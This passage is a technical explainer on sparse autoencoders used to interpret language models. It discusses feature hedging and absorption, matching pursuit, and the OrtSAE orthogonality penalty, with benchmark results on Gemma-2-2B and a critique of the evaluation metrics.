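Absorption can occur only when an SAE is large enough to have a latent for each feature. Chanin and colleagues studied an SAE too small for this, with a single latent for two orthogonal features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the latent learned the more common one correctly. When the second feature could occur only with the first, and did so 20% of the time, the latent mixed them, and its cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first.

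This mixture reduces the reconstruction error, an effect Chanin and colleagues call feature hedging. If the encoder and decoder share one direction and have no bias, and the activations are $f_1$ 80% of the time and $f_1 + f_2$ the rest, the direction with the lowest error contains 0.24 units of $f_2$ for every unit of $f_1$. This is close to what they observed.

Features that are only correlated can also cause hedging. When the second feature was present with probability 0.2 if the first was present and 0.1 if it was absent, the single latent mixed the two under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When the probabilities were reversed, the latent included a negative component of the second feature, and a stronger penalty didn't help. An SAE with two latents learned both features correctly in these cases, so correlation doesn't prevent an SAE from finding orthogonal features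 if it has enough latents.

Language models probably have more features than any SAE has latents. To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs, added 64 latents to a copy of each, and continued training both versions. If an old latent had been hedging, its decoder vector should change along the directions of the new latents once these can represent the missing features. The old decoder vectors changed more along those directions than along random ones. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it was still present with 65,536.

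However, random directions may be too easy a baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so even unrelated changes during training might fall mostly along directions that SAE latents use. The strong dependence on size is better evidence for hedging than the fact that the effect never reached zero.

### What SAEs assume about angles

A standard SAE doesn't require its decoder vectors to be orthogonal. The assumptions that Hindupur and colleagues derive are about separability. The encoder has separate weights, so it can cancel overlap between decoder vectors, as in the Detroit example. An SAE that uses the same vectors for encoding and decoding can't do this.

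Costa and colleagues, who include near-orthogonality in their definition of the linear representation hypothesis, base their SAE for hierarchical features on matching pursuit. This older algorithm picks the decoder vector with the largest inner product with the activations, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. In the earlier example, if only Christmas is present, the algorithm subtracts $a_1$ and nothing remains to activate December, even though the two features' directions have a cosine of 0.9.

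Matching pursuit can still assign the wrong values to overlapping features when both are present. For $h = a_1 + a_2$, the first step assigns 1.9 units to one feature and the second step assigns 0.19 units to the other, although the correct values are both 1. Further steps would gradually correct this but take more computation.

### Penalising overlap between decoder vectors

In *OrtSAE*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) build a preference for orthogonality into training. They argue that absorption and a related problem, feature composition, both create overlapping decoder vectors. In feature composition, an SAE merges independent features such as "red" and "square" into one latent for "red square". Penalising overlap should therefore discourage both problems.

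At each training step, the method randomly divides the latents into groups. For each decoder vector, it finds the largest cosine with any other vector in the same group. It squares these values, averages them, and adds a multiple of the result to the training loss. The formula uses the cosine rather than its absolute value, so in practice it penalises vectors that point in similar directions but not those that point in opposite directions.

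Korznikov and colleagues compared OrtSAE with three other kinds of SAE. ReLU SAEs penalise the total activity of the latents. BatchTopK SAEs, on which OrtSAE is based, keep only the largest latent activations in each batch. Matryoshka SAEs also require smaller subsets of the latents to reconstruct the model's activations on their own, which encourages them to learn general features. The table shows results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 70 latents active at a time.

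| Measure | ReLU | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | OrtSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (higher is better) | 0.784 | 0.843 | 0.811 | 0.836 |
| Average cosine with nearest decoder vector | 0.549 | 0.354 | 0.148 | 0.112 |
| Composition (lower is better) | 0.527 | 0.490 | 0.349 | 0.340 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.371 | 0.220 | 0.015 | 0.095 |
| Removal of spurious correlations (higher is better) | 0.144 | 0.308 | 0.385 | 0.322 |

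The penalty more than halved absorption relative to BatchTopK and only slightly reduced the variance explained. Results for Llama-3-8B followed the same pattern. In the main experiments, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE and BatchTopK were about equally good at producing latents that a language model could describe and at isolating concepts for a probe. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately but had less absorption and were better at removing spurious correlations.

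The composition score is weaker evidence than the absorption score. To measure composition, Korznikov and colleagues trained a second, smaller SAE to reconstruct the first one's decoder vectors, and counted a high explained variance as a sign of merged features. Nearly orthogonal vectors share few components, which makes them harder for the smaller SAE to reconstruct, so the penalty could lower this score without making the features more meaningful.

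The OrtSAE paper reports that 9% of OrtSAE's features were unique, compared with 1.5% for BatchTopK. A feature counted as unique if its cosine similarity with every feature of the other SAE was below 0.2. A feature can meet this test even if the model doesn't use it.

The penalty could also distort features that overlap. Suppose the features for Christmas and December have a cosine of 0.9 and never occur in the same text, and an SAE has one latent for each. Making the two decoder vectors exactly orthogonal would turn each about 32 degrees away from its feature. A single latent would then miss 28% of the squared length of its feature's vector. The SAE could fix the reconstruction by using both latents, but December's latent would then have a value of 0.53 on a text that contains only Christmas.

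OrtSAE balances the penalty against reconstruction, so it doesn't force exact orthogonality. An SAE with more latents could also give the shared part its own latent and use others for what distinguishes the two features. Korznikov and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a BatchTopK feature for the word "Queen" is a combination of two OrtSAE features, one for the word itself and one for titles and royalty. This looks like an improvement if the original latent had absorbed a general royalty feature. But if the model uses "Queen" as a single feature that happens to overlap with other royal words, OrtSAE has split that feature in two.

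Korznikov and colleagues didn't test OrtSAE on features known to overlap. The overlapping representations of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku would be a demanding case. It would be simpler to train OrtSAE on artificial activations with known representation vectors and check whether the orthogonality penalty makes its estimates of those vectors worse.
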